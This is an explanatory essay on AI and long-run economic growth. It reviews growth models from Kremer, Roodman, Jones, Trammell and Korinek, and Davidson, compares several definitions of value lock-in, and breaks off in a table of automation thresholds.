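# Whether AI-driven growth could stall or lock in narrow values and institutions, and what growth models and history say

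## What stalling and lock-in mean

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the goods and services people produce. For two centuries it has come largely from new technology invented by people. Some economists and philosophers now ask what would happen if AI systems did most of the work, including research. Growth could stall, meaning that the economy would stop growing. There could also be lock-in, meaning that the economy would keep growing, perhaps very fast, but under values and institutions that no longer changed. These are separate claims and need separate evidence.

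### Growth and growth models

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. For a growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts world economic growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, which means a doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, the economy would double every two to three years.

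Living standards depend more on output per person than on total output. If output and population both rise by 1% a year, the average person gets no richer. According to Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Either a stall or a boom would therefore break with the modern record.

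Economists explain output by what goes into it. Capital (K) is the stock of machines, buildings and software. Labour (L) is the work people do. A production function is a formula that turns these inputs into output (Y), and a common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where α, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, is about a third. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Economists work it out as a remainder. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year in which capital grows by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for one percentage point of that growth (a third of 3) and labour for about 0.7 (two thirds of 1), which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. Most economists read that remainder as technology, though it also picks up better management, better laws and errors of measurement.

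A growth model adds rules for how each ingredient changes over time. The usual rule for capital is that each year people invest a share s of output Y while a share d of the capital stock K wears out, so the stock changes by sY − dK. If technology and the workforce stay fixed, each new machine adds less output than the last, because the same workers have to run more of them. Eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out, and growth stops. In such a model, only better technology can keep output per person rising. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the growth rate of technology that makes workers more productive at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

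If AI lets machines do everything that workers do, a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce. Machines can then build more machines, and output can grow at a constant rate even if nobody invents anything.

### Two meanings of "explosive growth"

Writers on AI use "explosive growth" in two ways, and some apparent disagreements come only from this difference. Davidson means growth of world output above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, similarly mean growth about ten times faster than today's. Other economists mean growth whose rate keeps rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use this second meaning in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, growth becomes explosive when the boost that better technology and higher output give to research outweighs the growing difficulty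 of finding new ideas. Taken literally, the equations can then lead to a singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, so some limit missing from the equations would have to slow growth first.

An economy can meet either definition without meeting the other. Trammell and Korinek consider a world in which machines can replace workers but everyone still needs land, a fixed resource that earns 5% of income. The long-run growth rate is then the growth rate of technology divided by land's share, or twenty times the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, output grows by 30% a year indefinitely, which reaches Davidson's threshold even though the growth rate never rises. An economy that grows by 2% this year, 2.1% next year and 2.2% the year after has explosive growth in the second sense from the start, but at that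 pace it would need 280 years to reach 30%. The second definition is more useful for theory because a rising growth rate marks a real change in how the economy behaves, whereas 30% is a convenient round number. It helps if authors specify when they mean the 30% threshold.

### Slower growth, ceilings and the end of new ideas

"Stalling" is just as loose a word. It can mean slower growth, a ceiling on output or an end to new ideas, and people sometimes stretch it to include values that no longer change.

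Slower growth is the mildest of these. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would double only every 50 years or so, and at least a 10% chance to AI-driven growth above 30% a year. AI has advanced a long way since then, but the slow case is still a useful benchmark. An economy that doubles every 50 years grows about 1.4% a year and quadruples in a century, which would be disappointing but hardly a stall.

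Output has a ceiling, a level it can approach but never pass, if production needs a resource that is in fixed supply and has no substitute. Trammell and Korinek accept this logic but doubt that such a limit will bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that is not appreciably rising, and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use rose in step with output, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 290 years at 3% annual growth, and in about 32 years at 30%. An economy that stopped growing at a ceiling after such a boom would still be immensely rich, and its living standards could be very high.

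New ideas could also run out. Philosophers use the term "technological maturity" for the stage when essentially no major technologies are left to invent. Whether output would then stop growing depends on the rest of the economy. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, output levels off once technology stops improving. Without the land constraint, machines keep copying themselves and output keeps growing without new ideas. Output can also stall while technology is still improving. If an irreplaceable resource limits output, better machines won't raise it unless engineers find a way to produce more with the same amount of that resource.

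Stagnation means that growth in output per person, or technological progress, falls to about zero and stays there. The definition covers either one because the two usually go together in the models, though the machine-copying case shows that they don't have to.

An end to changes in values is separate from an end to economic growth, and growth rates don't measure it. People in an economy that had stopped growing could still change religion, argue, vote and revolt.

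### Three definitions of lock-in

Social scientists were studying how technologies and institutions become locked in before the current debate about AI. They start from path dependence, where a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes lock-in as the stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. Its usual causes, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), include sunk costs, organisational routines and coordination effects, where each user stays with a system because the others do. For example, a city built around the car would be very expensive to rebuild, though few people would expect its layout to last another thousand years.

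Writers on the long-term future mean something much bigger by lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky uses the term for key facts about society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, staying fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Three attempts to define the idea precisely have shaped the discussion.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that for humanity to lose its potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". His examples include extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and permanent dystopia. He defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change".

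Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject that wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make lock-in technically feasible. By their definition, a feature of society is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial chance afterwards. The probabilities are those that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. They worry most about value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. To count as value lock-in, this has to last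 for at least millions of years.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows but finds the term awkward. He prefers to call an effect "persistently path-dependent" if it could easily have failed to occur, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the future to be.

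A hypothetical council shows the differences. It has defeated every rival and governs the world under a written creed. Its members could vote to repeal the creed at any time, but they never will, because they believe in it and choose successors who believe in it too.

On a literal reading of Ord's wording, whether this case counts as lock-in depends on whose powers matter, because the council can easily make changes and nobody else can make any. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object to the wording for this reason. The problem gets worse if the rulers are AI systems designed to dislike certain changes, since it is unclear whether a being that could never want to repeal the creed is "able" to. Ord's dystopias include one that its own inhabitants want, so he would very likely count the council as locked in, and the problem is more with his wording than with his idea.

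Under the uncertainty definition, the creed is locked in from the day the council wins, provided that other creeds had a real chance until then. MacAskill would agree, as long as another council could easily have won and its creed would have made the future notably better or worse. He thinks rulers who could change course but won't are one of the central cases that "lock-in" should cover.

His definition and the uncertainty definition differ on smaller effects. MacAskill asks what follows if the United States rather than China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. In either case, the system of government might later change a great deal. If the result raised the chance of humane government in the far future from, say, 50% to 60%, it would matter enormously for the expected value of the future but rule out hardly any outcomes. That would be persistent path dependence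 but not lock-in. MacAskill sees no sharp line between the two, because nobody has said how large a reduction in uncertainty is "significant".

Lock-in does not require a ruler. Karnofsky describes a future in which societies never stop competing by force, so the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings end up filling most of the galaxy. He classes this as "predictable competitive dynamics", separate from lock-in by governments. It would still be value lock-in under the uncertainty definition, even though nobody chose it.

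The uncertainty definition is the most workable of the three because one can apply it without first settling who can do what. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that it does not separate a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument and, having reflected for a long time, is unlikely to change its mind. No one can observe lock-in directly, either. A regime that has lasted a century may be locked in or ten years from collapse, so any claim that lock-in has happened is partly a forecast.

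### Growing or stagnant, open or locked in

With both terms defined, there are four ways to combine them.

The world economy is growing today, and the future is open in the sense that no single set of values looks certain to prevail. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to rise by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). A world with an economy run by AI could also be growing and open. Karnofsky considers a future in which AI sets off an explosion of scientific progress and billions of years of unpredictable history follow.

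An economy can also grow under locked-in rule. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a burst of AI-driven progress, though disruptive, could let regimes entrench themselves and last an extremely long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine, for example, an AI-run institution that preserves reverence for a particular religion. That goal is compatible with building better power stations or faster spacecraft.

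Stagnation can occur without AI or lock-in. The economist Charles Jones has pointed out that standard growth models assume a constant or growing population. If the population shrinks instead, living standards may stagnate for those who remain. *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, contrasts this possibility with forecasts of an AI boom. People in a shrinking population could still change their governments and their views.

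A society could be both stagnant and locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that deliberately halts technological and social progress so that it never faces a situation it cannot settle using its founding values.

The second and third cases show that stalling and lock-in can each happen without the other, so ruling out one would not rule out the other. The two can still affect each other. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology, and value change then looks quite easy to avoid. That choice might also limit how long the civilisation lasted, because if it stopped inventing too early, it could be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

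## What models of past growth predict

World economic growth sped up for most of history, until growth in the richest countries settled at a fairly steady pace. Models that explain the acceleration tend to predict infinite output, often within a few decades of today, while those that explain the steady pace leave room for a stall. The models differ mainly in whether extra output leads to more inventors.

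### More people, more ideas

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that when harvests improve, population grows until people are as poor as before. William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, places him first in a long line of economists who feared stagnation. Malthus's argument describes the past fairly well. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, his notes for part of a graduate course in economic history, describes the years from 5000 BC to 1500 AD as a time when better technology increased the population but did not improve people's lives.

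In Malthus's account, output grows but income per person does not. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) adds that more people produce more ideas. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will make twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of them, and an invention takes the same work to make however many people use it.

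The two links together give an equation for population. Let P be population and A the level of technology, with the amount of land fixed. Output is A × P^(1−λ), where λ is the share of income that goes to landowners, so income per person is A × P^(−λ). If population always adjusts to keep income at subsistence, P has to grow 1/λ times as fast as A. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of land's share. At that share, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of technology is in turn proportional to the number of potential inventors, P. The growth rate of population is therefore also proportional to P, and with all the constants gathered into one number g,

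dP/dt = gP²

Exponential growth would have gP on the right-hand side, and the square makes a great difference. Dividing both sides by P² shows that 1/P falls at the constant rate g, so it reaches zero at a definite date. Starting from a population P0,

P(t) = P0 / (1 − gP0t)

which becomes infinite when t = 1/(gP0). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

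Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population going back to 1 million BC, comparing growth in each of 37 periods with population at the start of the period. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero, as the equation requires. The result held when Kremer dropped everything before 200 BC and when he used three other sets of population estimates. Taken at face value, that coefficient implies that population, starting from three billion in 1960, would become infinite in about 2023. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that doomsday would fall on Friday 13 November 2026.

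The correlation between rising population and advancing technology is weak evidence that one caused the other, because technology might have sped up for unrelated reasons. Kremer addressed this problem by comparing human populations that were almost completely separated around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges. The larger regions began with more people, so if population drives technology, they should have had better technology and denser settlement by 1500.

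| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and even some tools their ancestors had made. If population had no effect on invention, the two rankings of these four regions would match by chance one time in 24.

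Those odds are suggestive, but they account only for land area, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The equation also predicts the regions' ranking better than their actual densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needed a value of g more than six times the one from the population data. Even then, the equation predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure. Kremer attributes part of the gap to bad data and to treating the Old World as a single region, even though the Sahara largely cut off sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison is decent evidence that more people produce more ideas, but it gives little support to the exact square in the equation.

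### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) started from the estimates of world output that DeLong (1998) had built from population figures, and replaced the oldest figures with newer ones. In the May 2000 version, three "modes" fit the resulting series. World output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best smoothly accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the three modes, because they have more adjustable numbers.

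Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson calculated that another jump of the same size would make the economy double every one to two and a half weeks, and that it could come within a century. But this forecast is based on only three jumps, and the earliest is measured by comparing the spread of early humans with the growth of animal brains. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor".

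Growth in the industrial mode has already been slower than the model predicted. The fitted model put 2020 halfway between farming and industry, when output should grow at the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year, but output actually grows at about 3%.

The most careful attempt to fit a single accelerating process is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The model's central equation is roughly

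growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for decay. The exponent B matters most. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is one, the growth rate rises in step with output, much as in Kremer's equation. With any value above zero, output can reach infinity in finite time. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In Roodman's model a shock changes the level of output from which all later growth starts, whereas earlier studies had added random errors to a finished curve.

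Roodman fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. The median simulated history reaches infinite output in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The estimated chance of never reaching infinite output is about 1 in 10^69, which suggests that the model leaves something out. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model also implies a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043.

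Raising or lowering the ancient figures within their likely errors keeps the median date for infinite output between 2043 and 2050. Recent data make more difference. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so adding nineteen years of ordinary growth delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047. DeLong's figures up to 2000 gave 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman acknowledges that nineteenth-century output ran well above the model's predictions and that output since 1960 has fallen further and further below them. These errors run in one direction for long periods, whereas the model assumes independent shocks. The model also leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun and changes in how much people save as conditions change. When Roodman let production use up natural resources in one simulation, output shot upwards and then collapsed to zero. Roodman concludes that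 the world economy is probably less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might rise enormously or crash. I think the model deserves very little weight as a forecast for 2047, but rather more as a reason to doubt that growth must stay near 3%.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A single jump fits the evidence at least as well.

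The acceleration of population growth in Kremer's tables depends on an uncertain estimate for the year 1. His main source puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averages 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it. But John Durand, another historian he cites, gives a range for the year 1 with a midpoint of 300 million. With that figure, growth slows from about 0.043% a year before the year 1 to 0.035% after it, even using Durand's higher estimate for 1500.

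Replying to Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But growth has kept accelerating over most of the period since 1500, where the data are better, and Christiano argued that three separate exponentials fit this period badly. They also need more parameters, which should count against them. In his own reply, Roodman adds that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals one, when any value above zero would eventually produce runaway growth. Roodman grants that the data are bad and that growth may well have risen in separate episodes. He also thinks there is a significant chance that those episodes are over.

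The industrial revolution doesn't settle whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) places it almost exactly on trend, using what the group calls a very crude analysis. Roodman's model, fitted only to data up to 1700, makes output in 1820 mildly surprising. Garfinkel is right that ancient data can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a few jumps. That weakens the case for expecting acceleration by default, but it does much less to rule out another jump, because growth has already made at least one large jump and nobody has a well-tested theory of when they happen.

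### Why the acceleration ended

Kremer's simple equation assumes that population responds to better technology at once, but in his fuller model births take time. While technology improves slowly, population can keep up, so income per person hardly rises. But technology improves faster as population grows. Eventually even the fastest possible population growth can't keep pace, and income per person starts to climb.

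Kremer's model lets population growth rise with income at first, then fall as income increases further. In poor societies, more food means that more children survive. In rich ones, where wages are higher, parents give up more income for each hour they spend raising a child, and they tend to have fewer children and educate each one more.

That is broadly what happened. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had halved by 2019. Average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster's curve failed because people got richer and chose smaller families.

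Growth once ran in a loop in which more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This loop ended when parents stopped having more children as they got richer. Davidson argues that this one change can explain both the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150. In models where ideas get harder to find, the population has to keep growing just to hold growth steady, so Davidson isn't puzzled that growth in leading economies hasn't sped up since 1880.

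The explanation accounts for the end of the acceleration better than for the steady growth that followed. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Yet income per person grew by an average of about 1.7% a year over roughly the same period. If people are the source of ideas, something else must have made up for slower population growth.

### Solow, Romer and Jones

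In Robert Solow's basic growth model from the 1950s, only better technology can keep output per person rising. Solow took the rate of improvement as given. If total factor productivity grows by 1.3% a year and capital earns a third of income, output per person eventually grows by 1.3 divided by two thirds, or about 2% a year. The extra growth comes from the additional machines that a more productive economy builds. The model describes an economy with steady technological progress very well, but it can't predict a stall in technology because it assumes there won't be one. Roodman shows that if population, capital and technology all depend on output, steady growth becomes a rare special case, and the economy typically shrinks or explodes.

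Paul Romer's 1990 model brought technology inside the theory. It relies on the same property of ideas as Kremer's: any number of people can use an idea at once. In its simplest form, each researcher's work raises the stock of ideas by a fixed percentage, so

dA/dt = c × L × A

where L is now the number of researchers and c is a constant. The growth rate of ideas is then c × L. A constant number of researchers keeps growth going forever, and twice as many should double the growth rate. Charles Jones objected that nothing like this had happened. As Kremer recounts the argument, productivity growth held steady or fell after the Second World War, although a growing population should have raised it. Kremer thought temporary influences might have hidden the effect, but nobody has found an acceleration of the size that Romer's equation implies.

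Jones's own model lets ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With units chosen so that the constant disappears, it is

dA/dt = L × A^(1−β)

When β is zero this is Romer's equation. When β is above zero, each researcher adds a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas as that stock grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, L/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if L and A^β grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, and ideas grow at rate g, then n = βg, so

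g = n/β

In semi-endogenous growth models, people inside the economy produce the ideas that drive growth, but long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers increases, which most of these models tie to population growth. Better universities or larger research grants speed up growth for a while and leave the economy permanently richer. They don't change the long-run growth rate unless the universities keep improving or the grants keep growing.

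Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose estimates Roodman reports, put β at 3.1 for the United States between 1930 and 2015. At that value, each time the country's technology doubles, it needs between eight and nine times as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by 1/3.1, or about 0.32%, a year. At that rate it takes about 215 years to double. Most of the slowdown would come early. If growth in ideas began at 2% a year and the number of researchers rose by 1% a year, growth in ideas would fall to 0.7% after fifty years and 0.5% after a hundred.

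The result also helps explain why American growth has been so steady. At β = 3.1, ideas can grow by 1% a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3.1% a year, which is faster than world population has ever grown. A country can manage that for decades by moving a larger share of its people into research, but not forever, because the share can't pass 100%. On this reading, today's growth rate partly reflects a one-time shift of workers into research.

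How gloomy this is depends heavily on β, and estimates of it vary widely. Roodman adjusted the Bloom figures to measure research by spending and got 4.0. For the whole period since 10,000 BC, however, his own model gives roughly constant returns to investment in technology. Kremer combined ancient population growth with an assumed modern technological growth rate of 2% a year and got the equivalent of a β of about 0.6, and a slight bonus for having many researchers at once. With Kremer's numbers, population growth of 1% sustains technological growth of 2%, six times as much as with β = 3.1. I trust the modern estimate more for the next few decades because it rests on much better data, but it covers only one country over 85 years, and a new method of doing research could change β.

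### A shrinking number of researchers

Jones's equation also shows why living standards could stagnate if population keeps shrinking, since the number of researchers must then eventually fall. Let the number of researchers be L0 today and let it decline at rate η, so that after t years it is L0 × e^(−ηt). Moving all the terms in A to one side of the equation gives

A^(β−1) dA = L0 e^(−ηt) dt

Adding up both sides from today until year t gives

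A(t)^β = A0^β + βL0(1 − e^(−ηt))/η

where A0 is today's level of technology. Today's growth rate, g0, is L0/A0^β, which we can use to replace L0. As t grows, the exponential term vanishes and technology approaches a ceiling:

A0 × (1 + βg0/η)^(1/β)

The ceiling exists because the total amount of future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. If ideas are now growing by 2% a year and β = 3.1, the ceiling is 7.2^(1/3.1), or about 1.9 times today's productivity. After a century, productivity would be about 1.7 times today's level and growing by only 0.15% a year. The economy would have stagnated for practical purposes, although it would never quite stop improving.

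Under milder assumptions, productivity still has a limit, but a higher one. If the number of researchers fell by half a percent a year, productivity could reach about 2.3 times today's level. If β were 1, it could triple. Even an immediate tenfold increase in researchers, followed by the same 1% decline, would raise the limit only from 1.9 to about 3.8 times today's level. A one-off boost therefore doesn't help much, because only sustained research effort can remove the limit.

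Population decline is the clearest route to stagnation in any of the growth models, and it involves neither AI nor a shortage of resources. It leads to stagnation only if the decline lasts a very long time, no country restores its birth rate, and people remain the only researchers. The last assumption now looks the weakest.

### Machines as researchers

In Kremer's model, extra output supported more people, who could produce more ideas. In rich countries today, extra output mostly goes to comfort and education for a population that has nearly stopped growing. If AI systems can do research, companies can spend output on more of them. L in Jones's equation then no longer depends on how many children people have, and more output could again lead to more researchers. Davidson describes a similar feedback loop in which machines build more machines.

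Even if AI restores the feedback loop between ideas and output, growth need not explode if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects that forecasts of explosive growth rest on a "knife edge". In the model it criticises, slightly diminishing returns to machines and other capital slow growth, while slightly increasing returns send output to infinity. This is a good reason to distrust any particular explosion date, but it counts just as much against steady growth, because without new technology the model gives a constant growth rate only if returns are exactly constant.

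AI would also weaken the argument that a shrinking population leads to stagnation, because a growing stock of AI researchers could offset the falling number of human ones even if growth never exploded. With β = 3.1, though, the combined research effort of humans and AI would have to rise by about 6% a year, indefinitely, to keep ideas growing by 2% a year. If a shortage of chips or electricity eventually stopped that increase, technology would still improve, but more and more slowly.

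Politics and values hardly appear in any of these equations. Kremer treats the Mongol conquests, the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty as shocks that average out over thousands of years, but says that institutions may explain most of the differences in research over shorter periods. Values enter only through how many children people want and how much they save and invest. A permanent world government that left its scientists alone would not change any term in the equations. One that banned research would set L to zero and stop technological progress immediately, but the models can't be used to estimate how likely such a ban is.

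## When automation makes growth accelerate

Once machines can do people's jobs, extra output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output and, if they can also do research, more ideas. Whether growth then accelerates depends on which jobs machines take over and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Machines that make machines

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace workers. When σ is below one, whichever is scarcer, machines or workers, limits output. When σ is above one, adding machines can keep raising output even if the number of workers stays fixed. Trammell and Korinek put today's value at one or below. They examine what happens if AI pushes it above one, first in production and then in research.

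The simplest case is a machine that can replace a worker completely. Output is then

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B the amounts that each machine and each worker produces. Because machines can make machines, A is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 0.5, that people invest 60% of output, and that 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 25% a year (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.05) without any inventions. If inventors also raise A by 2% a year, growth reaches nearly 32% after ten years and keeps rising. The same 2% a year gives only steady growth when workers are the scarce input.

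This can happen even if machines don't replace people everywhere. They could do all the work of building machines while restaurants and hospitals still needed staff. If σ is exactly one in those services and machines account for a third of the income there, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If the stock grew 30% a year, consumption would grow 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case, because if σ is even slightly below one, consumption can eventually grow only as fast as workers' productivity.

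Rising wages could start the process without a sudden advance in AI. A robot that can do any job might at first cost too much to be worth building. As technology improves, wages rise while the robot's cost stays the same, and firms eventually switch to robots. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with capital earning a third of income, firms start building robots once the capital per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot that does one worker's job. So rapid growth should arrive eventually if such a robot is possible at any price. But the argument assumes that wages keep rising, and they could level off before robots become worthwhile if a shrinking number of researchers brings technology to a near standstill.

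Economic data up to 2025 show no sign of the switch. Trammell and Korinek report that machines and workers still complement each other, that growth isn't rising, and that computers and software don't make up a soaring share of the capital stock. They add that such data would give little warning of a boom that started in AI research. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it still leaves the theory without support from the economy so far.

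### Machines that do research

Automating research while people remain essential to the rest of the economy has a less certain effect. In Jones's model, growth in ideas settles at n/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose machines now do the research. If production still needs workers, output rises in proportion to A × L, technology times the number of workers, and so does the number of machines available for research. Putting A × L in place of L in Jones's equation gives

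dA/dt = (A × L) × A^(1−β)

and, as long as β is above one, a long-run growth rate of n/(β − 1). Better technology now pays for more researchers, which offsets part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The improvement is small if ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimated. With β at about 3, growth in ideas rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. If population stops growing, growth in ideas still falls toward zero.

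Growth could be much faster before it settles down. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months. But at β = 3, a lasting tenfold increase in research effort eventually raises technology to only about 2.2 times (the cube root of ten) the level it would otherwise have reached.

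But if β is below one, each improvement in technology supports more research than the next one requires, and growth explodes even though production still needs people. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why β might be lower for machines. One is that researchers' average ability has fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a company can run many copies of its best AI model. Correcting for that decline lowers β to about 1.7, which is still above one. Estimates are lower in computing, where chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, implying a β of 0.2. Estimates for AI software are also below one.

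Automating research alone may not raise growth. If some experiments have to wait for the results of others, extra researchers can speed up research only so much. Research may also need data that only real economic activity can supply. And a firm has little reason to pay for an invention if a rival will replace it within months, so faster research can discourage investment in research. Trammell and Korinek are therefore much more confident that automating production would raise growth than that automating research alone would, unless it hastens the automation of production.

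If machines do both production and research, the two effects reinforce each other. When machines can fully replace researchers, growth accelerates if β is below 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of income that goes to machines. At α = 1/3, β has to be below 1.5. As machines take over production, α rises towards one and the condition becomes easier to meet, whatever the value of β. Scarce natural resources could eventually reverse the acceleration. With β = 3 and machines doing all the work, growth stops accelerating once more than a third of income goes to natural resources. Their share is below 5% today, so a long acceleration could come first, but growth would then slow.

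### Adding up the feedback loops

A single β hides the large difference between chips, where new ideas have come easily, and the economy as a whole, where they have not. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat software, hardware and general research as separate sectors that raise one another's productivity. In their model, the growth rate keeps rising if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

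Each f is an automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines do instead of people. f_Y is the share in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in computer hardware research, and f_A in research on technology in the rest of the economy. β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each kind of research. As before, α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share.

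The condition comes from adding up growth rates. The amount of work AI can do is proportional to the quality of its software, the quality of its chips and the number of machines, so its growth rate, G, is the sum of their growth rates. If the number of people is fixed, all these rates are constant at the borderline between slowing and accelerating growth.

- If AI does a share f_S of software research, research effort grows at f_S × G, and software improves at f_S × G/β_S.
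- In the same way, hardware improves at f_H × G/β_H.
- General technology improves at f_A × G/β_A. A more productive economy also builds up more capital, so output and the number of machines grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.
- Automating production adds another f_Y × G to the growth in the number of machines.

These contributions add up to G times the left-hand side of the condition. If that side equals one, growth in AI's work sustains itself at a constant rate. If it is above one, each round of growth is larger than the last. If it is below one, growth fades unless an outside force, such as a rising population, keeps it going.

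Davidson and colleagues set β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2, β_A at 3.1 and labour's share at about 0.6. If machines do the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left-hand side is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 7.5f, which passes 1 when f is just over 13%. The table gives this threshold and three others, along with the results if β_S and β_H are twice as high.

| Where machines replace people | Automation needed | With β_S and β_H doubled |
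|---|---|---|
| Equally in all four sectors | 13% | 22% |
| Software and hardware research only | 17% | 33% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 40% |
| Software research only | 100% reaches the borderline | Not enough even at 100% |

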